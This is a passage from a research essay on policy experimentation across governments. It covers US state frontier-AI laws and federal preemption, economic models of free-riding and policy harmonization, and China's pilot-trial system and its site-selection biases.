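New York's original bill differed from California's law on definitions, duties and penalties. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with an amendment, which brought it closely into line with California's law. She signed it on December 19, 2025, before California's law had taken effect, so New York could not have been learning from that law's results. State officials may have learned what developers and a governor would accept, or they may have wanted to spare companies two sets of rules.

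California, New York and Illinois do not border one another, and Democrats control all three governments. This fits the recent pattern in DellaVigna and Kim's data, although three states are too few to establish much.

New York amended its law to match another state's, but that doesn't show how much wording all three states share. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) demonstrates a way to measure shared wording, using states' advice to schools. It counts the exact phrases of five, eight and ten words that each pair of documents shares, as well as sentences with nearly the same meaning. Utah's and West Virginia's documents, for example, share text with a template from TeachAI, an outside initiative. The counts don't show who copied whom, and, as with the model bills, shared wording is an imperfect guide to shared policy.

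Comparing states will probably reveal little about what the frontier laws achieve. The same few companies operate nationwide, and each is likely to write one framework that satisfies every state. If a company takes more care because of California's law, people in Texas benefit too, so Texas cannot serve as a comparison. Catastrophes are also so rare that none may occur under any of these laws, even if the laws do not reduce the risk.

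California requires a yearly review of its frontier AI law. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the review checks whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and developers. It does not assess whether the law has made anyone safer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law makes companies disclose their intentions without verifying that they comply.

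Incident reports will provide some data, though a rise in reports could mean either more incidents or better reporting. Illinois's audits may produce more useful evidence because they check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Researchers could then compare a company's conduct before and after the audits began, but they would have no unaffected state as a control.

### The dispute over preemption

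Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, could end these differences. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress renewed their attempt in November 2025. On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. This threat is the same kind of coercion as the highway money, although an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Six months later, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

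In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The freeze would have covered laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, leading developers would have faced audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

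The main proposals in Congress have since moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block individual models without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

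Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard could follow. State laws and a federal standard could coexist, since the bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force.

The case for one national rule is stronger for frontier AI than for most subjects because developers release the same models everywhere. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that differences between the New York and California bills raised concern about a patchwork of requirements. A dangerous model could also do harm far from the state that failed to regulate it, whereas Brandeis defended state experiments as carrying no risk for the rest of the country. A strict state rule, in turn, affects companies and customers in states whose voters had no say in it. Because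 these effects cross state lines, differences in state AI rules produce less evidence than differences in housing or school policy would.

The case for state variety rests partly on constitutional limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase those laws. The practical argument is that nobody yet knows which requirements reduce the risk. Under a single national rule, the country might settle on published frameworks before anyone had tested stronger measures, much as Gewirtzman feared that states would settle early on a mediocre policy.

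Leaving regulation to the states does not guarantee variety, as New York's amendment showed, and free-riding may lead states to experiment too little. But a state can still try something that its allies and the federal government have not. A three-year freeze starting in June 2026 would probably have stopped Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, before they produced any evidence.

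## Why does federal experimentation rarely produce learning, and can a centre repair the incentives?

State officials sometimes learn from one another's results, but most state policies produce few results worth learning from. Critics of the idea of states as laboratories blame the way states adopt policies and the incentives of the people who adopt them. A centre can pay for better trials. Some economists argue that it can also improve trials by making clear that it will impose a single policy on everyone after they end.

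### Policies that nobody designed as trials

Gardner points out that governments, unlike scientists running experiments, adopt policies in the hope of doing some good, and any knowledge is a by-product. The evidence therefore emerges haphazardly, in forms that other states can rarely use. Gardner doubts that citizens would accept proper experimental methods. He also wonders whether the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection would let a state treat similar people differently just to compare them. These doubts apply to national governments as well as to states.

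Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a policy succeeded. Gardner imagines a state that makes it harder for prosecutors to use illegally obtained evidence, which protects privacy but lets some criminals go free. Even if judges elsewhere knew how much crime the rule had caused, they would still have to decide how much crime the extra privacy was worth. Gardner thinks only the people of that state can judge whether the change improved life there. This objection is weaker when states share an aim. Fifty governments that all want to reduce homelessness can compare how many people each policy housed, even if they disagree about how much to spend.

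State experiments are also hard to evaluate because a policy's effects can cross state borders. Golden and Levinson, in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law* (2024), give the example of Colorado, which legalized the sale of marijuana while neighboring states still banned it. People from those states could buy it in Colorado and take it home. Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue Colorado in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case. A researcher who compared Colorado with Nebraska would probably underestimate the law's effects, because some of them also occurred in Nebraska.

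States often lack the means to run a good trial. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, describe officials with small budgets, short legislative sessions and little expertise. Golden and Levinson cite the legal scholar Robert Schapiro, who argues that differences in state schooling and health care may reflect unequal resources more than different preferences. Differences in results between a rich state's program and a poor state's may therefore reflect the states' resources rather than the design of the programs.

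Governments and courts may not read even good evidence. Strumpf (2002) reports in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Gardner says judges who invoke the laboratory metaphor mostly list what other states have done, without seriously assessing the results.

Edward Rubin and Malcolm Feeley concluded in *Federalism: Some Notes on a National Neurosis* (1994) that centralization is necessary both to start experiments and to carry them out effectively, as Golden and Levinson report. According to Gardner, they also observed that the national government had organized and financed the most significant experimental programs of recent years. One reason experimentation needs a centre is that a useful set of trials includes some policies that are likely to fail. Gewirtzman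 notes that no state will volunteer for such a policy, and that the American system has no central body to assign one.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

The best-known economic objection is free-riding. Suppose a trial of a new homelessness program costs the district that runs it 4, and has a 30% chance of finding a method worth 10 to each of ten districts. A district that considers only its own interest will decline, because its expected benefit of 3 is less than the cost, even though the expected benefit to all ten districts is 30.

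They would do even better with several trials. Suppose each trial tests a different program with the same odds, and a second success adds nothing to the first. A second trial adds 21, because it matters only in the 70% of cases when the first fails. The sixth adds about 5, which is still more than its cost, but the seventh adds only 3.5, which is less. The ten districts should therefore run six trials, which would give them an 88% chance of finding at least one program that works, but left to themselves they run none.

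Lowering the cost of trials only partly solves the problem. If a trial costs 2, one district will run one alone, and a second district will add another because it expects a benefit of 2.1. A third would expect only about 1.5, so the districts stop at two trials, although eight would be best for the group. The two districts that run trials each expect a net gain of 3.1, while each district that waits expects 5.1, so every district has a reason to delay in the hope that others will go first.

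A centre can fix this with grants, but it may have to pay for most of each trial. If a trial costs 4, a grant of slightly more than 1 is enough to get the first one. A district considering the sixth trial expects to gain only 0.5 from it, so it needs a grant of 3.5. Funding all six trials at that rate would cost 21, far less than the expected benefit of 88.

Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) connected free-riding with politicians' incentives. Golden and Levinson summarize the argument as saying that the wish for re-election, effects on other places and migration together lead state and local governments to run few useful experiments. Rose-Ackerman considered prizes and grants, and concluded that the central government may often find it cheaper and easier to hire private firms or use its own agencies than to persuade local politicians to experiment.

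A grant may fail to encourage experimentation because it compensates the district but not the politician. Suppose a governor has a 70% chance of re-election, which a successful trial would raise to 80% and a failed one would cut to 40%. If the trial has a 30% chance of success, running it lowers the governor's chance of re-election to 52%, even if the centre pays the whole bill. A governor who is likely to lose might make the opposite choice. If that governor's chance is 20%, and would rise to 60% after a success and fall to 10% after a failure, running the same trial raises it to 25%. Strumpf finds that political ambition can increase or reduce experimentation, depending on how elections work. A centre that openly assigns a trial might help a cautious governor, who could blame the centre if the trial failed.

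The same fear of blame also limits what states report. Gewirtzman notes that state leaders have strong reasons to hide bad results, and that a state worried about free-riders may choose not to collect or share data. A centre that pays for a trial should therefore also secure the right to publish the results.

Free-riding requires states to use one another's results. A state that would ignore its neighbor's findings, as the 30 cities often ignored the results of their own trials, gains nothing by waiting for them. So the worse states are at learning from trials, the less free-riding can explain why they run so few.

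### Who does the experimenting?

Despite these obstacles, states keep adopting new policies. Tyler and Gerken list laws on climate change, voter identification, gun rights and gun restrictions, among others. They argue that this happens because networks of interest groups, activists and funders do much of the experimenting that people credit to states. The networks do research, write model bills and talking points, and put electoral pressure on the officials who vote on the bills.

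Tyler and Gerken give an example from Iowa, where Republicans won full control of the state government in 2016. State officials then passed a new law on public-sector unions, with a great deal of outside help in designing and promoting it. The law drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills. An affiliate of the State Policy Network, an association of right-leaning think tanks, published briefs supporting it. The Iowa chapter of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian group, ran advertisements and pressed lawmakers to pledge their votes.

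A national network has much less reason to free-ride than a district does. If it wants a program to spread to all ten districts in the earlier example, it counts the full benefit of 30 and will spend 4 on a trial. But it cares more about getting the program adopted than about learning whether it works. Tyler and Gerken say these groups push their agendas wherever they have political leverage, and results from those places may not hold in the rest of the country. A network also has little to gain from publicizing a failure.

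Fifty legally independent governments may therefore be running only a few experiments, because the same networks supply ideas to all of them. A coordinator that counted governments would overestimate the variety, as it would if it counted AI agents that all ran on one model. Keeping the centre out of state affairs would not solve this, since the networks cross state lines. Tyler and Gerken want courts to set ground rules for competition between networks instead of trying to protect state autonomy. They worry most that a party controlling the federal government will use its power to stop the other party's states from experimenting.

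A coordinator could also use the networks' rivalry by offering to fund trials only if a policy's supporters and opponents agree beforehand on where to test it and how to measure success. An AI adviser drafting laws for many governments would do much of what these networks do, and could have a similar effect on variety.

The political scientist Jacob Grumbach is more pessimistic about national networks in *Laboratories Against Democracy* (2022). Golden and Levinson report his argument that states controlled by opposing parties now belong to separate "scientific" communities, which do not copy each other's successes or reject each other's failures. He also argues that some states have experimented with ways to restrict voting, draw favorable districts and exploit gaps in campaign finance law.

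Experiments with election rules can damage the process that is supposed to correct mistakes. Brandeis assumed that a state would experiment "if its citizens choose", but Golden and Levinson point out that officials who manipulate elections can keep policies that most citizens do not want. A coordinator that protects every local difference could protect this manipulation too, so it needs some rules that no unit may experiment with.

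Bunk's *American Federalism Isn't a Boon for Democracy*, a review of Grumbach's book, quotes him as writing that the transfer of power to states since the 1970s "has coincided with" weaker democratic institutions, rising inequality and polarization. This broader historical claim is harder to assess because many other things changed over the same period.

States can also suppress experiments at lower levels. Golden and Levinson cite a 2020 article by Joshua Sellers and Erin Scharff about states that overrode city rules on subjects such as minimum wages, firearms and plastic bags. If a coordinator transfers power to fifty states to increase variety, it may lose the variety among thousands of cities.

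### Do independent districts try different things?

Free-riding can affect which policies districts test as well as how many trials they run. Strumpf's basic model has two regions and two periods. In each period, a region uses either a familiar policy with a known result or a new one with an uncertain result. The new policy may work better in one region than in the other, but each region's result helps predict the other's. Independent regions choose for themselves after seeing each other's results, while a central government must use the same policy in both.

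The central government experiments more than independent regions do when the new policy is likely to work about equally well across regions. One trial then informs every region, so independent regions are most tempted to wait for others to try it. Adding more regions increases the centre's advantage for the same reason.

Strumpf also found a case that favors independence. When several new policies are available, a region that can watch its neighbor test one may learn more by testing another. If each of two policies has a 30% chance of working, the regions have a 30% chance of finding a success when both test the same one, and a 51% chance when they test different ones. Relying on a neighbor's information can therefore lead regions to divide up the search without anyone telling them to.

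Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, reject the assumption that a central government must treat every region alike. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in the previous five years. Strumpf had defended the assumption on the grounds that regions have their own legal powers, that voters resist receiving the less promising policy, and that a centre may struggle to monitor many programs at once. These are good reasons to expect difficulties, but they do not make it impossible for a centre to vary policy across regions.

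Cai and Treisman expect a centre that can vary its policies to choose a better mix of trials than uncoordinated districts would. In their model, the districts all test the most promising policy, while a central government tests several.

An example shows how this can be true in some cases and Strumpf's result in others. Suppose policy X has a 40% chance of working everywhere and policy Y has a 30% chance. A policy that works yields 10 a round in each district that uses it, and a policy that fails yields nothing. After a first round of trials, districts may use only policies that have worked. If every other district tests X, a district that switches to Y loses 1 on average in the first round but gains 1.8 in the second, because Y might work when X has failed. It switches, as Strumpf would expect. If Y's chance is only 20%, the district would lose 2 and gain 1.2, so it stays with X. But if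 one of ten districts had tested Y, the ten together would have gained 12 on average in the second round. Independent districts therefore tend to neglect the less promising policies, and a centre could pay a district to try them.

Cai and Treisman's main argument uses a model of elections in a country with three districts, where candidates compete by promising policies. A local candidate has to please the one district that votes, but a national candidate can win with two of the three. Suppose a trial would cost its host district 12 and has a 30% chance of finding something worth 10 to each district. The three districts together expect a benefit of 9, so the trial isn't worth running. But a national candidate who promises to run it in one district will beat one who promises no trial, because the other two districts each expect to gain 3 at no cost.

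In Cai and Treisman's model, independent districts experiment too little and central governments usually experiment too much. But the centre can also run too few trials when everyone ought to take part, because voters in the winning coalition would prefer others to take the risk. The model ignores differences in competence between central and local governments, though Cai and Treisman note that local officials may know their districts better. Their result suggests that an elected coordinator could place its riskiest trials in districts whose votes it doesn't need.

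### Why districts might choose awkward policies on purpose

Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, let districts choose how far apart their experiments are. Their basic model has two districts that want different versions of a policy, such as a health reform that relies more or less heavily on markets. All the versions lie along a line, and each district has a favorite point on it. The districts go through three stages:

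1. Each district picks the version it will work on.
2. Each decides whether to pay for an experiment. A success makes that version better by 1 for any district that uses it.
3. Both districts see the results, and each adopts either its own version or its neighbor's.

A district also bears a cost if its final policy differs from its favorite, and this cost grows faster as the distance between the two increases. In one of Callander and Harstad's examples, this cost is the square of the distance, and an experiment costs 1/4 and succeeds one time in three. The figures below apply their formulas to this example, with the districts' favorites 0.3 apart.

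When a district's neighbor experiments at the neighbor's favorite point, the district's expected payoff is 0.286 if it experiments at its own favorite point and 0.303 if it waits and copies any success. The district therefore waits, and the neighbor loses the chance to benefit from a second experiment.

The neighbor can prevent this by working on a version that the waiting district would like less. In equilibrium, each district works on a version 0.27 beyond its own favorite, on the side away from its neighbor, so the two versions are 0.83 apart. Each district then expects only 0.179. Both would be better off if they agreed to work on their favorite versions, but each would then gain by waiting instead.

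The best joint arrangement moves the experiments in the opposite direction, with each district shifting 0.07 towards its neighbor. This puts the versions 0.17 apart and gives each district 0.290. Each district gives up a little by shifting, but it can more easily adopt its neighbor's version if its own experiment fails and the neighbor's succeeds.

The awkward versions reduce what the districts gain from each other. When a district's own experiment fails, it can copy the other's success. After subtracting the extra loss from the poorer fit, it gains 0.95 under the best arrangement, 0.91 if both districts work at their favorite points, and only 0.75 if both move apart. More variety can therefore mean less useful learning. A coordinator that measured only the distance between policies would see almost three times as much variety as the districts' own preferences warrant, and might think the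 system was working well.

Callander and Harstad's districts choose different experiments to make their information less attractive to others, whereas the regions in Strumpf's model divide the labor because they want more information.

Some natural difference between districts helps. If their favorites are 0.5 apart, neither is tempted to wait, so both can work at their favorite points, and each expects 0.25. In this example, that is more than they expect at any other distance, including zero. If their favorites are less than 0.24 apart, keeping the neighbor from waiting isn't worth it, so one experiments and the other free-rides. In *Experimentation* (2012), an early presentation of the model, Callander and Harstad illustrated the benefit with California, which experiments with liberal policies because no other state will.

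### Harmonizing after the experiments

Callander and Harstad then add a weak central government that cannot tell districts what to test or whether to experiment. It acts only at the last stage, when it harmonizes policy by making both districts adopt the same version. If only one experiment has succeeded, it picks that version. If both succeeded or both failed, it picks the version closer to the national median voter's preference, which nobody knows in advance.

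This turns the earlier stages into a tournament, in which the winner keeps its own policy and the loser has to adopt it too. A district that does not experiment might have to live with its neighbor's failed policy, which it would never have chosen for itself. Experimenting gives it a chance to avoid that. Moving its policy towards the centre also improves its chances when the median voter chooses, although a district still avoids moving so close that its rival would stop experimenting.

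In the example, the prospect of harmonization reduces the distance between the versions from 0.83 to 0.56 and raises each district's expected payoff from 0.179 to 0.206. The versions are still farther apart than the districts' favorites. When the favorites are more than 0.41 apart, the districts shift their experiments towards each other, as they would in the best arrangement.

Harmonizing is wasteful in itself. If both experiments succeed, each district would prefer to keep its own version, and without harmonization it could. Harmonization helps only by changing what districts do beforehand, in anticipation of it. When experiments are more likely to succeed than fail, the effect on incentives reverses, because a district may invest in a successful experiment and then have to abandon it for its neighbor's. In the basic model, harmonization can therefore beat independence only if experiments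 fail more often than they succeed. In the example, the districts' favorites must also be less than 0.35 apart.

The remedy also ends the variety. Once both districts use the same policy, there is no other to compare it with, and it may be hard to notice if it stops working well. Callander and Harstad suggest that a centre will then hand the issue back to the districts to restart the tournament. They think this happened with American welfare policy in the 1990s. The political scientist Jenna Bednar describes a sense at the time that the federal government had run out of ideas. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the centre being willing to admit that its policy needs replacing.

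A well-meaning centre might also fail to carry out its threat to harmonize. After two successful experiments, it would do better to let each district keep its own version, and districts that foresaw this would have no tournament to compete in. Callander and Harstad show that harmonization becomes worthwhile in its own right when districts benefit enough from sharing a policy. The threat is therefore most believable for things like emergency radio systems, where the case for a single standard is already strong.

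### Cheaper remedies

Harmonization is one of several ways to discourage free-riding. Callander and Harstad also consider having districts that copy pay districts that innovate. Suppose a district in the example pays its neighbor 0.06 whenever it copies the neighbor's success. Waiting now earns 0.283, slightly less than the 0.286 from experimenting, so both districts can work at their favorite points.

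Making copying less effective also helps. If a district got only 84% of the benefit of a success it copied, it would no longer gain by waiting. Copying would always lose some of the benefit, but districts would stop distorting their experiments. A coordinator therefore has another reason to be cautious about sharing everything at once, besides the loss of variety that fast copying causes on rugged problems.

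| Arrangement | Distance between the two versions | Each district's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint arrangement | 0.17 | 0.290 |
| Independent districts | 0.83 | 0.179 |
| Centre harmonizes afterwards | 0.56 | 0.206 |
| Copying captures 84% of the benefit | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| Copier pays the innovator 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.286 |

In this example, a small payment brings the districts almost to the best result and lets them remain different. Callander and Harstad prove more generally that if the centre can set the payment freely, independent districts with payments always do better than harmonized ones.

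In practice, it would be hard to decide who owes what. Political scientists have struggled to show that one state copied another, and a state could try to avoid paying by rewording the policy or saying it had the idea first. A centre could prevent these disputes by paying a prize from its own funds to any district whose policy others later adopted. It would still need a rule for deciding when two policies are the same, and officials would have a reason to overstate the evidence for their policies.

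### How well does the model fit real governments?

Callander and Harstad show that independence always beats harmonization if the number of districts is at least 1 divided by an experiment's chance of success. If that chance is 30%, four districts are enough. With fifty governments, harmonization could do better only if the chance were below 2%. When many districts experiment, at least one other will almost certainly succeed, so a district gains little by adding a success that the centre will probably not choose. The tournament is therefore a poor remedy for a coordinator with many units, which is also where free-riding is worst.

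The basic model also assumes that everyone can see whether an experiment worked. If results are noisy or officials hide their failures, a centre may impose a bad policy on everyone. The model treats a success as equally valuable in both districts, apart from the loss from distance, but a real housing program might fail in a town with no empty flats. Districts in the model must finally choose one of the two versions they have tested, whereas a real state might combine parts of both. That would weaken the threat of an awkward policy, because a neighbor could keep the useful part and change the rest.

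In the basic model, a district gains nothing when its neighbor copies it, but many politicians do gain when others copy their policies. Gewirtzman describes "policy evangelists", states that want their policies to spread because it would build a politician's national reputation or because a policy becomes more useful as others adopt it. Such a state would choose a version that appeals to others and publish evidence in its favor. National networks have the same motive. Where these motives are strong, states overselling attractive policies is a bigger danger than states choosing awkward ones.

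Callander and Harstad present no evidence that states choose awkward policies to deter free-riders. Variety among states could easily have other causes, such as different voters or networks. Their model is most useful as a caution for a coordinator that rewards units for being different. Such a reward could produce policies no other unit would want. It could be better to reward a unit when others find its results useful.

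### Replies to the critics

Golden and Levinson accept that trial and error by the states can be "useful and pragmatically instructive", but they would drop the comparison with laboratories. A trial without a control group can still show that a program costs far more than planned or that nobody enrolls in it, which is enough information for many later decisions.

Gewirtzman also argues that differences between states make up for some of their failings. He imagines two countries, each with nine states choosing among ten policies for cutting power plant emissions. Each state starts at a random policy on the list, compares it with those on either side, and moves only if one of them is better. In the first country, every state judges policies by economic cost, so the states can get stuck on four different policies, only one of which is among the three best overall. In the second, three states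 judge by cost, three by effectiveness and three by political acceptability, so they can end up testing eight of the ten policies, including the best three.

He argues that free-riding is weaker in the second country too, because a policy that suits one state is less likely to suit another. But the best policies in his example are determined by the sum of the three scores, which none of the nine states calculates. Someone would have to collect all three measures from every state to learn which policies were best. A coordinator could do that without choosing the policies, and the states' different priorities would lead them to keep trying a wide range of policies.

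There is some direct evidence that state experiments have improved policy, but not much. Volden's findings on children's health insurance are one example. Gardner mentions another, *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which the Supreme Court considered how to stop the police from making illegal searches. The Court relied on the experience of California, which had found other remedies "worthless and futile" before it began to exclude illegally obtained evidence from trials.

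Gardner calls this a rare exception. Gewirtzman cites studies both for and against the view that federal policymakers usually pay attention to the states. One of them, by David Lowery and colleagues (2010), found little evidence that changes in state policy agendas influence the national agenda.

A centre helped produce the learning in both successful cases. Congress set the states a shared aim for children's health insurance but let them keep their different programs. In *Mapp*, the Supreme Court learned from the variation among the states and then ended it by requiring them all to exclude illegally seized evidence.

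## What happened when governments ran experiments from the centre?

China's central government has been testing policies in selected places since the 1980s, on a scale few other governments have matched. In the United States, federal agencies have paid for trials of new policies or let states run them, with much stricter rules of evidence in some programs than in others. Central control got many trials started in both countries, but it did less to make the results reliable or to make officials act on them.

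### How China tests a policy

*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) describes how a trial usually proceeds. A ministry publishes guidelines and chooses "experimentation points" (*shidian*), the places that will try the policy first. It assigns some sites and invites volunteers for others. Typically it picks provinces, which then pick cities or counties, and each site writes its own plan. If the centre judges the trial a success, it promotes some sites as models and extends the policy nationwide. If not, it usually lets the trial stop expanding without openly cancelling it, so officials elsewhere may never learn why it failed.

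In 2011, for example, China's central government launched a trial of carbon emission trading in five large cities and two provinces, all among the most developed places in the country. The policy went national in 2021. A trial of insurance against farming disasters began in 2017 and reached 14 provinces, but did not expand further.

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gives the best-known favourable account of this system. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he calls it "experimentation under hierarchy" and argues that it brought major economic change despite strong political opposition. Local officials look for solutions, while central leaders set the aims, protect promising attempts and decide what spreads. In *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), he adds that local initiatives seldom got far without senior support, but that the centre also needed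 them because it often did not know which policies were possible. Heilmann thinks the Soviet Union's more rigid system lacked this source of ideas.

Heilmann argues that even failed trials could be useful. In the mid-1980s, China began small trials that combined changes to state-owned firms, the bureaucracy and welfare. The trials soon stalled, but in his view they taught officials about the costs and risks of reform. Leaders drew on that experience when outside shocks, such as the Asian financial crisis, pushed them into larger reforms.

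Heilmann writes that trials worked well where political elites could benefit from supporting private and foreign business. They largely failed to improve the provision of social goods, which would have needed active public supervision and strict central enforcement. He acknowledges that researchers can only infer policy learning afterwards, from changes in debates and decisions. His account explains how trials could have helped China's reforms, but it cannot show how the reforms would have gone without them.

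### Which places got the trials?

Wang and Yang tested how informative the trials were. The figures here come from their 2021 working paper, and the version published in 2025 reports the same three main findings. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 experiments in them, led by 98 ministries and commissions. The data leave out local attempts that the centre never endorsed. About 54% of the trials that had ended led to national policies.

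For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person at the trial sites, in the year before the trial, with that of places of the same rank that did not take part. They compared cities and counties only with others in the same province. The trial sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments, compared with about half if sites had been selected at random. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in roughly half of the experiments, compared with about one in ten under random selection.

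This is positive site selection, which means running a trial in places that are more likely than average to succeed. It makes a policy look better than it is. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of the trials, says that sites should be fairly representative, so the centre was not following its own guidance.

There could be good reasons to start in richer places, for example because their governments may be better at running complicated trials. But the bias was slightly larger in trials led by a single ministry than in those that several had to coordinate. It was also larger when the centre had not set a timetable for extending the policy, which is when it had the most to learn. Wang and Yang also simulated governments with aims besides learning, and even these would seldom have chosen sites as unrepresentative as the real ones.

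### How careers affected the choice

Wang and Yang suspected that ambitious local leaders were seeking out trials. Leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such increase. Wang and Yang measured each city leader's career incentive by estimating the leader's chance of promotion each year from age, time in office and rank. A leader close to retirement, for instance, has little left to gain.

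Wang and Yang compared each city with itself as its leader aged or a new one took over, because ambitious leaders may work in richer cities, which would make a simple comparison between cities misleading. They also allowed for changes that affected every city in the same year. A city joined about 0.13 more trials a year when its leader's estimated chance of promotion was 10 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.06. This estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level.

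Two further checks support the explanation. The incentives of a city's previous leader did not predict how many trials it joined. The link also appeared almost entirely in trials run by ministries that work through local governments. City leaders have little influence over other ministries' trials and get less credit for them.

Ministries also favored provinces where their ministers had worked, assigning them about 29% more trials after the minister was appointed. The centre also avoided places with recent protests. Assignment from above therefore introduced its own bias, but by Wang and Yang's test, 61% of the experiments with assigned sites were representative, compared with 36% of those open to volunteers. Career incentives and favoritism together account for nearly half of the positive site selection.

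### Efforts that other places did not repeat

Local leaders could also improve a trial's results by spending more on it. Wang and Yang looked at a county's spending in the trial's policy area as trials began, and compared it with the county's spending in other areas and with other counties' spending. Each additional trial raised spending in its area by about 5%, and the increase was greater where leaders had stronger career incentives. Counties outside the trial showed no similar increase when the policy went national.

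The centre could have corrected for rich sites and extra effort when it judged the results. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at windfalls that had nothing to do with the policy. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on their terrain and on national interest rates. A windfall from this source can improve a county's results during a trial, but it isn't evidence that the policy works. Doubling the windfall nevertheless raised the chance that the policy would go national by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

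A policy was also more likely to go national if a leader with a stronger career incentive took over during the trial. An incentive one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's raised the chance by about 7 percentage points. Both effects suggest that the centre did not fully discount local luck and ambition.

After policies went national, their average effect on economic growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than at the trial sites. Counties that differed more from the trial sites in income and public finances gained less. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with growth that was about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower, when average growth was about 8%. Because most trial sites were rich, national policies may have widened the gap between rich and poor regions.

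A reform that gave counties more control over their finances shows how the choice of trial sites can mislead. In the first two years, the sites were much richer than other counties, but by 2007 the centre was choosing poorer ones. Wang and Yang found that richer counties benefited from the reform while poorer ones did worse, so a centre that evaluated the reform after only two years would have seen mostly the gains. They estimated that nationwide, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out.

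Positive site selection also occurs outside China. Wang and Yang note that Allcott (2015) found it in an American program that encouraged households to save energy.

### What the Chinese system achieved

The county finance reform also shows the system working better. The trial eventually included more than 1,100 counties, both rich and poor, and the centre did not extend it nationwide. The centre similarly declined to extend almost half of all completed trials, even though it had thought each promising enough to start. The bias towards rich sites also shrank somewhat over the years.

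China largely avoided the shortage of trials that free-riding can cause. Local leaders wanted to take part instead of waiting for others, because successful trials helped their careers. Wang and Yang suggest that competition for promotion may even have produced too many trials. Cai and Treisman's model also predicts too many trials under central governments, but for a different reason. Wang and Yang's results show that the centre learned less from its trials than it could have, but they did not compare China's approach with adopting policies nationwide without any trial, which might have gone worse.

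Many new policies also began outside the centre's formal trials. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 82% of the policies in use in prefectures, the level of government between provinces and counties, had started locally, and most of those spread without any explicit action by the centre.

Some of that spread depended on politics more than results. According to Luo and colleagues' 2026 summary, adoption of a policy fell by about 40% after the official who started it left office. The official's departure does not make the policy less effective, so the official's advocacy probably explains much of its earlier spread. Officials competing for the same promotions were also slightly less likely to copy each other.

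### China after 2013

Local variety declined after Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012. The share of a typical prefecture's policies that the centre had started or adopted rose from about 30% before then to 42% by 2020. Local versions also became much closer to the central text. Luo and colleagues found that this similarity roughly doubled whether or not they counted slogans, so local governments were adapting the substance less.

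The rewards for officials changed at about the same time. Before 2013, officials who were one standard deviation more innovative were about 8% more likely to be promoted. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who were unusually quick to carry out central policies gained a similar one. The timing suggests that the new rewards reduced local innovation, although much else in Chinese politics and the economy changed then too.

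Luo and colleagues also examined the drawbacks of centralization, using policies that promote particular industries. Policies that came from the centre were 18% to 22% less well matched to local industry and private investment than policies without central involvement. Better-matched policies did more to raise output, exports and patents. Centralization helped useful policies spread between rival officials, but the researchers estimate that its harms were more than four times its benefits. That figure is a rough calculation for industrial policy and may not apply to health or education.

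Formal trials have continued, but officials may have less choice about joining them. Wang and Yang counted 76 new experiments in 2013 and about half as many in 2020. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues from two city-level cases that experimentation has not necessarily declined, but has become an obligation that the centre imposes on local governments. If so, the number of trials is a poor measure of how much freedom cities have to try something different. Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, found that in earlier decades the first counties to adopt locally invented reforms were typically on the political margins, where the centre watched less closely.

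### American waivers

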